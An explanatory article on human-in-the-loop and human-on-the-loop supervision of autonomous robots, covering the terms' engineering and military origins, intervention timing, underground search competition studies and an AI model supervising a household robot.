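# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop supervision of autonomous robots in high-stakes work

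## What the two terms mean and where they come from

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop supervision are two ways for people to oversee autonomous robots, which sense their surroundings and choose their own actions within an assigned task. Such robots now inspect industrial plants, search tunnels and collapsed buildings, and drive passengers through cities. Their mistakes can injure people or wreck equipment, so operators seldom leave them unsupervised. A robot with a human in the loop waits for approval before acting, whereas one with a human on the loop proceeds unless the supervisor intervenes.

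An inspection robot in a chemical plant may reach a closed door that its arm can open. With a human in the loop, the robot stops, sends a picture of the door and waits for a person to approve. With a human on the loop, it opens the door and drives through while a person watches on a screen, ready to stop or redirect it. If the supervisor is away, the robot waits in the first case and continues in the second. If gas has leaked behind the door and the supervisor knows it, requiring approval delays the robot briefly but prevents an accident, while monitoring prevents one only if the supervisor reacts before the door opens. If the room is harmless and forty more doors follow, a robot that needs approval stands still for part of its shift, and the supervisor has forty more pictures to check.

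In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a given robot decision does not take effect until a person makes or approves it. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the robot decides and acts on its own while a person monitors it and can stop or redirect it. Both terms describe how a particular kind of decision is supervised, so the same robot may open doors without approval but need approval before it closes a valve. When nobody can intervene, writers describe the human as out of the loop.

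### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

The idea predates the terms. In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how people on the surface could operate undersea robots. He distinguished teleoperation, in which a person directly controls a robot's movements from a distance, from what he called supervisory control. Under supervisory control, the robot runs its own loop, in which sensors feed a controller, the controller drives the motors, and the sensors register the result. The person is outside that loop and can monitor, operate or reprogram it through a longer loop of their own. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Humanwashing* that Sheridan and his co-authors' diagram of this arrangement may be one of the earliest to show such a loop.

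Sheridan and William Verplank also proposed a ten-step scale of automation in 1978. In the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated in 2000, the person does everything at step one. At steps two to four the computer offers options, then narrows them down, then suggests one. At step five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At step six it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts. From step seven on, it acts without waiting for the person. At step seven it always reports afterwards, at step eight it reports only if asked, and at step nine it reports only if it selects the event for reporting. At step ten it ignores the person altogether. Human-in-the-loop supervision ends at step five, and human-on-the-loop supervision begins at step six. At both steps the computer forms the plan and the person can refuse it, but if the person doesn't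 respond, the computer acts only at step six.

Wilson and colleagues find much the same thing across the scales that followed, where levels usually differ in a mixture of sequence (who makes the first suggestion) and initiative (whether the machine acts unless someone halts it, or only when instructed). Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea of levels by splitting a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allowing each part its own level. For example, a search robot can be almost fully automatic at spotting a human shape in a camera image and still leave the conclusion to a person.

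A scale with full human control at one end and full automation at the other implies that more of one means less of the other. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman instead treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that designers should often aim for a high degree of both, as Xu (2026) recounts in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*. The door robot gives some support to this view, because a robot that plans its own route, opens doors smoothly and stops within a tenth of a second of a command is both more automated than a crude one and easier to control. The single scale still describes an individual decision well enough, because the door opens either before or after someone has agreed to it.

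### "On the loop" in American military writing

Military planners did much to spread the phrase "on the loop". The U.S. Air Force's long-range plan for drones, *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), equates supervisory control with "man on the loop" in one of its ten assumptions. Air Force doctrine describes combat as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The planners expected computers to shorten that cycle to microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047, too fast for a person to carry out any of the steps. Humans would therefore monitor the execution of certain decisions, and could still override the system or change its level of autonomy during a mission.

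The meaning of "loop" changed between engineering and doctrine, from Sheridan's circuit of signals between sensors and motors to the Air Force's cycle of a commander's decisions. The Air Force also wanted to reduce staffing, and expected that having one crew control several aircraft could cut the operators needed for transit flights by up to 40%. Oddly, the plan describes that scheme as having a man *in* the loop. The Air Force replaced the plan five years later with *RPA Vector* (2014), but the phrase had spread by then.

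The terms spread partly through critics. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, quotes the Air Force's sentence about the move from "in" the loop to "on" it. The report sorts robotic weapons into three classes. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons do both under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons do both without any human input. The report also counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the weapon is "effectively" out of the loop, a qualification that applies well beyond weapons.

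Two days after that report appeared, the Pentagon issued the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. Its glossary defines a "semi-autonomous" weapon as one that engages only targets a human operator has selected. A "human-supervised autonomous" weapon selects and engages targets itself but is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The glossary doesn't define either loop term, but Human Rights Watch (2013) matched the second category to its own on-the-loop class, and readers have switched between the two sets of terms since.

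The match is looser for the in-the-loop class. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in after launch on a target that a person chose beforehand. The person is in the loop only when choosing the target, not during the flight. The Pentagon also requires that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform not pick new targets by itself if it loses its radio link, so it can attack only those an authorized operator has already selected. An on-the-loop robot that loses its link, by contrast, keeps running without a supervisor unless its designers have given it a safe stop, a state it enters, usually by halting, when it cannot continue safely.

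The revised policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), uses "operator-supervised" where the earlier text had "human-supervised". The change is smaller than it looks, because Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the policy dropped the word "human" but still defined an operator as a person. Neither version covers unarmed unmanned platforms, so neither has governed rescue or inspection robots. Civilian robotics shares the military's vocabulary but not these rules, and that vocabulary is unsettled even in the military, where it originated. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, reports that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

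### Definitions that disagree

Perhaps the clearest civilian definitions of the two terms come from aerospace engineers. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, call a system human-in-the-loop when it takes no action without a person's approval. In a human-on-the-loop system, the machine acts independently while a person receives status updates and gives guidance. They also tie each arrangement to the time available. Approval suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Monitoring suits cases where a person may be too slow or need not approve everything, and leaving the human out may suit places where regular communication is impossible.

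European policy uses the same terms differently. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, define "human-in-the-loop" as a person's ability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, which the group said is often neither possible nor desirable. "Human-on-the-loop" means that people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. A third term, "human-in-command", means that people can oversee the system's activity as a whole and decide when to use it.

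The two terms can also reflect how many machines a person supervises and from where. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Colonel Brandon Baker, then the Air Force's director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, contrasted a pilot controlling one aircraft with a pilot "on the loop" in charge of a fleet of small drones that largely operate by themselves. Here "on the loop" means something close to a central operator, and "in the loop" means a person engaged in the decision at hand. Shneiderman's design metaphors, as Xu presents them, are similar. "Control centers" oversee automated systems, while "tele-bots" keep a human in the loop through continuous remote control.

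| Source | In the loop | On the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | The weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command | The weapon does both, and an operator can override it |
| Hobbs and Li | The machine takes no action without a person's approval | The machine acts independently while a person follows its status and gives guidance |
| EU expert group | A person can intervene in every decision cycle | People can intervene during design and monitor the system in use |
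| Baker, in Air & Space Forces Magazine | One pilot controls one aircraft | One pilot has charge of a fleet that largely flies itself |

Because the definitions differ, a manufacturer could truthfully advertise the same robot as having a human in the loop or on the loop. Suppose one person watches only the door robot and always has a stop button within reach. Under the definitions used by Human Rights Watch and by Hobbs and Li, the person is on the loop because the door opens without approval. Under the EU group's wording, the person could count as in the loop because they can intervene in every cycle. Baker's contrast might also put them in the loop, since one person is supervising one machine. Asking whether the action waits for a person's agreement removes the ambiguity, and the answer does not depend on how many robots the person supervises or how far away the robots are.

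The number of robots still matters because one person can supervise only so many before performance falls, a limit engineers call the fan-out. Approving each decision takes attention, which tends to keep the fan-out low, so a fleet operator usually ends up on the loop. The two kinds of supervision can be combined, however. In Baker's own example, the pilot would be on the loop for the flying, but a human would still decide on airstrikes.

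### The supervisor's role and the supervisor's place

Some supervisors in the loop work close to the robot and others work in a distant control room, and the same is true of supervisors on the loop, although people often picture the first kind nearby and the second far away.

| | Supervisor on site | Supervisor at a distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Human in the loop** | A technician beside the inspection robot looks through the window in the door and approves the opening (an invented case) | Operators steer nuclear-emergency robots by remote control |
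| **Human on the loop** | A safety driver sits in a self-driving test car and can brake or take the wheel | An operator follows a team of search robots that explore by themselves and redirects one now and then |

The nuclear case comes from *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), a report on a five-day exercise in Karlsruhe by the emergency service that the German nuclear industry set up for reactor accidents. The report recommends gradually adopting variable autonomy, in which control can pass between person and robot during a task. This would move some of the robots' decisions from the upper row of the table to the lower. The search team case comes from *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), a study of sixteen search missions in which operators often described their own involvement as minimal.

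The rows differ in who has to act first, and the columns differ in what the supervisor can know. The technician at the door can smell gas, feel that the handle is hot or remember that a colleague went in ten minutes ago. A supervisor in another city has the camera picture, the sensor readings and whatever someone thought to put on the map. On-site knowledge is what people at the scene know or can sense that is missing from the robot's data. It depends on where the supervisor is, so adding an approval step does not supply it. A remote supervisor who relies on a clear picture of a clean door will approve opening it whether or not there is gas behind it.

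Distance also causes latency, the delay between an event at the robot and its appearance on the operator's screen, or between a command and its effect. Latency slows approval and can make monitoring useless. However, a person on site may be exposed to the danger the robot was meant to keep people away from, and cannot easily supervise robots at several plants at once.

### One rescue robot under both arrangements

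The two arrangements can be combined in a single machine. In *Hector UI*, Fabian and von Stryk (2025) describe the control screen that their group at the Technical University of Darmstadt built for rescue and inspection robots. The group used it in competitions, including a 2023 event in which a robot mapped part of a nuclear plant and located radioactive samples. An operator can drive the robot with a gamepad, as in teleoperation, or order basic actions, such as moving to a point on the map, and let the robot work out how to carry them out. In the third option, which the designers call supervisory control, the operator hands the robot the whole mission.

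Under supervisory control, the operator sees the planned path and the task list and can pause or stop the mission at any time. For navigation, the operator is therefore a human on the loop. But the robot's software may also request a person's input. Fabian and von Stryk give the example of confirming a possible victim. For that decision, the operator moves into the loop without manually changing modes. This division makes sense because a rescue robot makes route choices constantly and can usually reverse them, whereas reports of victims are few and a false one could send rescuers into a damaged building for nothing.

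Much of the interface is designed to keep the operator from misreading the situation. The whole screen changes colour with the operating mode, because people who forget which mode a machine is in give it the wrong commands. Each camera view shows its frame rate and latency so that the operator can judge how old the picture is. The screen also has an emergency stop, but the designers warn against relying on it in critical situations because the command travels over an ordinary network and may not arrive. The hardware stop switches work independently of that software. To make a change that the current behaviour does not support, the operator must first halt the mission. "Can stop or redirect" therefore covers several powers of different strength, and a remote supervisor may have only the weaker ones.

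### Situation awareness and the intervention window

To use any of these powers, a supervisor first needs situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley describes as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The operator of the door robot must perceive that the gripper has closed on the handle, understand that this is the door to the pump room and anticipate that gas will flow into the corridor. A failure at any of these stages is enough to make the operator mishandle the situation. For example, the operator may see the gripper clearly on video but not know which door it is holding.

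Automation tends to weaken this awareness because information that would have gone to the person goes to the machine instead. Requiring approval partly counteracts the loss by putting each decision in front of someone, but it does not guarantee that they understand it. A supervisor who has approved two hundred harmless doors may approve the next one without reading the request. This is an example of automation complacency, in which people check a machine less because they have come to expect it to work.

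A supervisor on the loop also works against the clock. The intervention window is the time between the first sign of a robot's error and the moment when stopping it no longer helps. For monitoring to prevent the harm, the following must hold:

*latency + time to notice + time to understand + time to command < intervention window*

Latency counts in both directions, and a heavy robot also needs time to stop. In an invented example, gas can escape eight seconds after the robot grips the door handle. The picture takes one second to reach the screen. The supervisor needs two seconds to notice the problem, two to understand it and one to press stop, and the command takes one second to reach the robot. The total is seven seconds, so the door stays shut. If the radio link degrades and each direction takes two seconds, the total is nine, and the supervisor is too late despite reacting just as quickly.

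The inequality also explains why an operator can have an override but be unable to use it in practice. Human Rights Watch cites the military analyst Peter Singer on C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Its operator has a veto but only half a second to use it, which is barely enough time to notice a problem, and few operators will challenge what they see as the machine's better judgment. The Pentagon's definition requires that operators be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. In effect, this requires giving them enough time, but the definition doesn't specify how many seconds.

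Machines can intervene within much shorter time windows than people can. In F-16 fighters, the usual roles are reversed, and the pilot flies while software watches for an impending crash into the ground and takes over if necessary. According to Hobbs and Li, the designers let the software act only after a human pilot would have, so that it does not interfere with low flying, and it has since been credited with saving thirteen pilots. It can wait that long because it needs almost no time to detect the danger and command a response.

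An in-the-loop robot has no intervention window of this kind, because it doesn't act until someone approves. But the approval may still have a deadline, so requiring it is the cautious choice only where waiting is safe. The operator of Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, must give the command to fire, and must do so almost immediately or the interceptor is useless. A robot waiting for approval in a burning building is in a similar position.

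### An invented mission of 500 decisions

In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, a robot makes 500 decisions on a mission and gets 10 wrong.

With a human in the loop, a person reviews each decision and catches 80% of the errors, so 2 of the 10 errors get through. Reviewing 500 decisions at 20 seconds each adds 10,000 seconds of waiting to the mission, or about 2.8 hours.

With a human on the loop, the robot never waits for the person. The person notices 50% of the errors and acts within the intervention window on 80% of those. Out of 10 errors, 10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 6 get through.

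Approval stops four more errors, with a delay of 2,500 seconds, or roughly 42 minutes, for each one. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the errors. It clearly is if each error would release gas into a corridor. If each would only blur a photograph of a gauge, the robot could retake the picture in less time. In a search for survivors, 2.8 hours of waiting may do more harm than all ten errors.

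The result is sensitive to the rates. If the monitoring supervisor noticed every error and still acted in time on 80% of them, only 2 would pass, the same number as under approval but without the delay. If the supervisor instead noticed half and always acted in time, 5 would pass, so this team would gain more from a better display than from a faster link. If complacency cut the reviewer's catch rate under approval from 80% to 40%, 6 errors would pass, the same as under monitoring, and the mission would still lose its 2.8 hours. Reviewers also reject good decisions, and if they mistakenly refused 2% of the 490 correct ones, they would block about 10 useful actions.

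Combining approval and monitoring can give a better balance of time and errors than using either alone. Suppose that 50 of the 500 decisions are hard to reverse and that 6 of the 10 errors fall among them. If a person approves those 50 and monitors the rest, approval stops 4.8 errors on average and monitoring stops 1.6. That leaves 3.6 errors and cuts the waiting time to about 17 minutes. The Darmstadt interface works this way, since the robot navigates freely but asks a person about victims. The approach depends on designers knowing in advance which decisions are dangerous, because an error in a class they thought harmless is only monitored, which is the weaker check.

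### An objection to the metaphor

Wilson and colleagues would prefer most writers to stop using the loop metaphor. They object to the use of "human in the loop" to reassure people about software that helps make decisions in fields such as healthcare and finance, a practice they call "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They argue that these systems don't form a loop, because a loop returns to its starting point, while information enters a decision system from many places and the outcome does not routinely flow back to each of them. The metaphor also blurs two situations that need different treatment. A person whom colleagues keep "in the loop" receives information and normally need not act, whereas a person in a control loop changes what the machine does. Wilson and colleagues think that describing a human as in, on or next to the loop tells readers little about what that person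 does.

They make an exception for robots. They reproduce Sheridan's diagram as a real human-in-the-loop system because instructions flow back from the person to the motors. They also accept that remote human supervision has always been inherent to robotic design in a way it has not been for abstract decisions. The door robot meets their test because the supervisor's command reaches the gripper and the camera shows the result.

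The exception supports the use of the word "loop" more than it supports the claim that a person in or on the loop makes the robot safer. That person may still be too late, too busy or looking at the wrong screen. Wilson and colleagues ask who is involved, where they are positioned, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any meaningful effect, all of which apply to robots. They also cite Michelle Vaccaro and co-authors' review of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and in cases where the AI was already better than the person. This evidence weakens the assumption that adding an approver to a capable robot must improve its decisions, and the 80% catch rate in the invented mission is an assumption of that kind. The evidence cannot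 show that supervising a robot is futile, because it concerns decision systems, most of which have no motors and no intervention window.

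## Searching tunnels with a robot team: what an operator's interventions add

More direct evidence about supervising robots comes from the Subterranean Challenge, an underground search competition organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams sent robots into unfamiliar mines, caves and urban underground spaces to look for objects that might matter in a rescue, such as a mannequin standing in for a survivor, a mobile phone, a backpack or a pocket of carbon dioxide. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and reported within five metres of its true position. The final took place in Louisville, Kentucky, in September 2021.

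Once the robots had entered the course, only one person on each team could communicate with them. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes how the winning team's "Human Supervisor" managed every robot from a computer outside the entrance. The rule was meant to minimize human intervention and force the robots to be highly autonomous, according to *CERBERUS* (2022), the team's account of its earlier runs. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022), by NASA's entrants, points out that this reversed the usual staffing of planetary exploration, in which a team of operators and scientists controls one rover. To help the supervisor, the NASA team developed an assistant program called Copilot. According to *NeBula* (2021), it treats the supervisor as one more member of the robot team and schedules everyone's tasks around the available radio links and the supervisor's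 workload.

DARPA also capped the number of reports each team could submit, at 40 for 20 hidden objects in the earlier events and 45 for 40 objects in the final. A team that hoped to find everything in the final could therefore make only five mistakes. The robots' object detectors produced many false alarms, because a detector sensitive enough to work in an unfamiliar tunnel also reacts to things that only resemble a backpack, so teams had the supervisor check detections before submitting them.

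The supervisor was in the loop for reports and, while the radio link held, on the loop for movement. When the link failed, the robots had to carry on without anyone supervising their movements.

### Twelve runs with and without an operator's help

A team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tied for the top score in the final and lost on a tie-breaker. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, a 2025 journal paper by researchers at CSIRO and Monash University, examines what the operator contributes. It covers sixteen missions, four of which were earlier hour-long runs in natural caves in Queensland. In those four hours, the team found 16 of 44 objects, and the operators drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes. Most of those interventions sent robots into new areas. Because the operators did so little, the researchers wondered whether the robots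 needed them.

They tested this in twelve half-hour runs at a CSIRO site in Brisbane. Two operators each ran six missions over three days, with three or four robots and 16 objects per mission. In half the missions, the operator could drive a robot, set waypoints (points on the map for the robot to travel to) or change the area it was exploring. In the other half, the operator launched the robots but could not direct their movements afterwards, even if a robot was stuck or heading for ground the operator knew it would struggle to cross.

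| | Operator could intervene | Operator could not direct the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled by all robots | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time to the first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from a robot's detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
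| Average time from review to scoring | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

With an operator directing them, the robots found 11% more objects and covered 11% more ground. Much of the benefit seems to have come in places that were hard to get through. In one run without intervention, a robot squeezed past an obstacle in a narrow passage and then stopped exploring because its software generated no new task on the other side. The operator thought that driving it briefly or setting a couple of waypoints would have got it going again. Intervention made less difference on the third day's course, which was easier to cross. The robots covered about the same amount of ground with or without it, and in one pair of runs, the robots working without intervention found all 16 objects four minutes sooner.

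Operators seldom took direct control. For 70% of the mission time they used "directed autonomy", assigning tasks or marking priority areas and leaving the robots to work out which of them should go and how. The robots ran without direction for another 12%. The researchers give two different figures for teleoperation: just over 1% of mission time, and an average of two minutes per run, or about 7%. One operator explained that with a joystick in hand "you can't do anything else", so driving one robot through a door meant neglecting the others.

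On a standard workload questionnaire, the operators rated the missions they directed as significantly more demanding mentally and physically, more rushed and more effortful. They also took longer to process what the robots found. The two average delays between a detection and a scored report added up to nearly three and a half minutes when the operator was also directing robots, compared with about 1 minute 40 seconds when they were not. In a real search, a survivor's location could go unread for that time while the operator helped another robot through a gap.

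The delay may overstate the downside of intervening, however. The researchers had not asked the operators to score objects as fast as possible. Operators who could intervene could also correct a wrong label or position before submitting it, which takes time. Having less to do did not guarantee prompt review either. After one run without intervention, an operator admitted leaving a few reports until near the end after being "distracted by robots doing cool things".

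### What the comparison leaves out

An operator confirmed every detection in all twelve runs, so the 81 objects in the "autonomous" runs also depended on a human in the loop. The experiment measures how much it helps to have a human on the loop supervising movement when someone is already in the loop checking reports. It cannot show how many points the robots would have scored, or how many false reports they would have sent, with nobody checking.

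A safety observer, also a human on the loop, walked behind each robot and could press an emergency stop if it was about to damage itself, a building or a person. One operator said they could leave that worry to the observers and would have been more stressed if they alone had been responsible for stopping the robots. This operator also believed that in some places they would not know enough from a distance to protect a robot. The other said they could not tell that a robot had a motor fault until they checked on it and saw that it had not moved. Because the observers were there, the experiment shows little about how safely a remote operator could manage alone. The count of safety events, two against three, is also too small to settle this, since one more fall would have made the totals equal.

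Some of the nine-object gap may also come from operators correcting reports rather than from changes in where the robots went. In the runs without intervention, operators were not allowed to correct an object's label or location, even when the robot's pictures gave them enough information. In the first mission, an operator made at least one such correction and believed the point would have been impossible without it. Two other objects missing from the 81 were classified only after the half hour ended.

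The order of the runs is another weakness. In each session, the operator could intervene in the first run but not in the second, which used the same course. By the second run the operator had already seen the layout and many of the objects, which would make it easier to judge the robots' detections. This probably improved the results of the runs without intervention. If so, the true benefit of intervening is larger than nine objects, and intervening adds less review time than the table suggests. Alternating the order would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of intervening.

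Six runs per arrangement is also a small sample, and both operators were experts with about a hundred earlier runs each. They worked in a building in the middle of the course, where the researchers had already placed radio relays to provide reasonable communications throughout. A less experienced person with a poor link to a real tunnel would probably add less. The result is still a useful estimate of what skilled intervention can add under good conditions, about one and a half of the 16 objects per run.

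After watching the robots work alone, both operators were more confident in them and said they would intervene less often. One recalled a cave run outside the experiment in which operators took over because they distrusted the software, then rolled the robots over and damaged them. Greater confidence could also turn into automation complacency if the next tunnel is harder. The researchers saw no sign of complacency, but one would not expect it in three days of short missions with alert experts.

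### A supervisor who corrected the robots' reports

Team MARBLE, from the University of Colorado Boulder, benefited greatly from letting its supervisor edit the robots' reports. The team had planned for very limited human contact with the robots, and its software passed their findings to DARPA through a rigid process. At the Tunnel event, the first of the competition, the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location. The team then changed the software so that the supervisor could correct a report before sending it. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team scored 17 objects over four runs, 8 of them only because the supervisor had corrected the location. Seven other submitted reports matched no real object, so the human check did not remove every false alarm.

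The misplaced objects shared a cause. Each robot measured its starting position and orientation at the entrance gate, and a small angular error there grew into a large error in position further in. After the event, the team compared two of its robots' maps and found that they disagreed by almost 4 degrees in the worst case. For an object 100 metres from the gate, an error of 4 degrees gives:

*100 m × tan 4° ≈ 7 m*

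That is outside the five-metre limit, which an error of this size reaches at about 72 metres. A robot that measures everything from the same faulty starting point cannot easily detect the error, but a supervisor who can compare maps and pictures from several robots has a better chance.

Mistakes were also easier to correct in the competition than they would be in a rescue. Supervisors learned immediately whether a report had scored, so they could adjust the location and try again while they had reports left. A rescue team would usually learn that a location was wrong only after someone had gone there.

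MARBLE finished third in the final with two wheeled and two four-legged robots. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) accounts for all 40 objects on the course. The robots never got near 15 of them. The team scored 18 of the other 25. Eleven of those came from robot reports that the supervisor passed on unchanged, and two came from reports in which the supervisor had changed the object's location. The supervisor found the remaining five in the robots' video after the automatic detectors had missed them.

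One further object failed to score because its reported location was too far off, and six went unreported. The supervisor received the information for three of those six but missed it because of the heavy workload. The other three were in places from which the robots could not transmit. More radio relays might have recovered these, but they would also have sent more video to a supervisor who was already missing objects. The workload included sorting through the detectors' camera reports. The supervisor went through 21 of them to score six objects, because ten were false alarms and five were repeats.

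The team had not originally planned to send video to the supervisor and added it with a simple configuration change. Four of the five sightings came from live pictures. The fifth, a helmet, came from stored images that the supervisor went back through near the end of the hour. The distant supervisor caught errors that the robots could not catch themselves, but this depended on the team's decision to send the pictures.

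After launching the robots, the supervisor took manual control five times. The two most important interventions were four minutes spent steering a robot into a narrow cave passage and ten minutes spent steering another through fog that its planning software could not handle. Together these led to eight of the team's 18 points. Two more interventions, of about 20 seconds each, were precautions to keep robots from leaving the course. In the remaining one, the supervisor spent more than three minutes trying to get a robot down a flight of stairs but failed because the connection kept dropping.

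Nobody repeated the run without these interventions, so some of the eight objects might have been found anyway. But a robot that cannot plan a path through fog is unlikely to find objects behind it. The supervisor could spend ten minutes on one robot only because the others did not need attention. The team had limited itself to four robots so that one person could keep track of them all, a practical judgement about fan-out. Biggie and colleagues conclude that autonomy and intervention support each other, because robots that handle most tasks alone leave the supervisor free to help with the few they cannot do.

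### When novices and experts intervene

The supervisors in these missions knew their robots well. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (January 2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues studied people with a wider range of experience. They classed 27 staff and doctoral students from CSIRO and Monash as 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experienced users. Each participant watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel maps and run into trouble at planned points, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. They could intervene once per map by placing a waypoint. Everyone saw the same recorded behaviour until they intervened, and the researchers then simulated what the robot would have done with the waypoint.

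Novices intervened earliest, reacting to obvious signs such as a robot stopping or coming close to a wall. Intermediate and experienced users gave the robot more time to recover on its own, and waiting generally worked better. Waypoints from these two groups led the robot to cover significantly more ground than it did alone, while novices' waypoints made no significant difference, and a few made matters worse. The direction users chose also mattered. Experienced users tended to send the robot away from the trouble, but on one map novices and intermediate users sent it into the narrow tunnel where it would get stuck.

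Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their ability. On average, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, experienced users at 6.8, and intermediates at 4.2. Eight of the 27 participants did not answer this question, so the averages come from small groups. But if the pattern holds, a manager who chooses robot supervisors by their confidence will not reliably pick the people whose interventions help.

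The experienced users' patience suited the failures in the simulator. A robot stuck in a tunnel usually loses only time, so the intervention window lasts for minutes and letting the robot try again does little harm. The window is far shorter when a robot is losing its footing. One of MARBLE's four-legged robots slipped on a slick rock in the final, fell over and took no further part. An operator who habitually waits ten seconds to see whether a robot recovers would be too late to prevent such a fall. The experiment doesn't show whether experienced users would have recognised the difference and reacted faster.

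On one of the four maps, the robot did better without help. It made steady progress until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. Such errors are hard for a supervisor on the loop to notice, because the robot keeps moving and everything on the screen looks normal.

Most participants said they would rather have the robot ask for help than decide for themselves when to step in. All but two said they would help if it asked, and those two had no preference. Like the Darmstadt robot's questions about possible victims, such a request brings a person into the loop for a single decision, so the supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly. But it works only for problems the robot can detect. The robot that turned back into the explored tunnel was not stuck, so nothing would have prompted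 it to ask.

The published statistics make the differences between the groups look more certain than they are, because the tests treat the 108 interventions as independent even though each of the 27 people made four. There were also only five experienced users. Each person could intervene only once per map, so the study cannot show whether novices would have learned from a bad waypoint and placed a better one.

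### An AI model in the supervisor's place

An AI model can also supervise a robot. In *Body and Soul* (November 2026), Shen, Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the supervisor of a simulated robot doing household tasks, such as putting two pieces of broccoli in a pot and stirring them. The robot's movements came from a "policy", a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. The researchers used the policy without further training.

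GPT-6 Astra typically checked the camera images after every eight seconds of motion. If the current step was progressing, the policy carried on. If the step had stalled or the robot was handling the wrong object, the model usually reworded the instruction first. In one task, the robot had to fetch a tool for peeling a cucumber, and the model told it to pick up the peeler with the green handle. The robot brought a knife instead. The model then took over the arm, guided the gripper to the peeler and handed control back to the policy, which finished the task. Ordinarily, the model could take over only after two failed physical attempts at the same step.

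This is mostly on-the-loop supervision, but the simulation paused until the model responded, and these pauses took up 87% of the running time. A model that slow would often respond too late to intervene if the robot kept moving.

On 200 test scenes, the policy completed 57.5% of tasks alone and 70.5% under supervision. The researchers separate two effects. Let *b* be the share of tasks that the policy completes alone, *r* the share of those successes that it keeps under supervision, and *s* the share of its failures that the supervisor rescues. Then:

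*success under supervision = b × r + (1 − b) × s*

GPT-6 Astra rescued 37 of 85 failures (43.5%), and the policy kept 104 of its 115 successes (90.4%). The overall success rate is therefore 0.575 × 0.904 + 0.425 × 0.435 = 0.705.

The formula also applies to human supervisors, and it shows why intervention becomes harder to justify as robots improve. If a policy already succeeds 95% of the time, supervisors can rescue only the 5% of runs that would fail, but they could spoil any of the others. Even with a rescue rate of 43.5%, supervision would lower the overall success rate if it spoiled more than about 2% of the successes. The CSIRO operators caused this kind of loss when they rolled over working robots in a cave.

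Some of the rescues would have happened without the model. In a control run, the researchers repeated the original instruction to the policy every eight seconds. The policy completed 56.5% of the tasks, slightly fewer than before, but it succeeded in 15 of the 37 scenes that GPT-6 Astra had rescued. The other 22 rescues are better evidence that supervision helped. The control run also failed on all 11 tasks that the policy had originally completed but failed under supervision. The model had intervened in all 11, but it may not have caused every failure, because the policy may complete some of those tasks only some of the time.

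The researchers then tried the same supervision rules on four other policies in 50 of the scenes. Rescue rates ranged from 9.5% to 16.7%, compared with 30% on those scenes for the policy they had used to develop the system. Together, the four policies lost only one of their 59 successes. Overall success rose by 8 to 10 percentage points for all five policies, but most failures remained.

Supervision seldom failed because the model didn't intervene. The policy failed both alone and under supervision in 48 of the 200 scenes, and the model intervened in 46 of those. After it intervened, some corrective grasps missed, some objects fell, and in several cases the policy could not find its target once the model had returned control. In three of the scenes that the policy completed alone but failed under supervision, the takeover software kept the gripper closed after a missed grasp, which made a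 second attempt impossible. The model also occasionally misread the situation, and once told the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn.

The robot succeeded more often when the model only reworded the instruction (19 of 31 tasks) than when the model took over the arm (20 of 65). The comparison is not entirely fair, because takeovers usually came after more difficult failures. Still, it suggests that a supervisor is most useful when the robot has the skill to do the job but has misunderstood it. The researchers did not independently label every stall, so they cannot say what proportion the model noticed.

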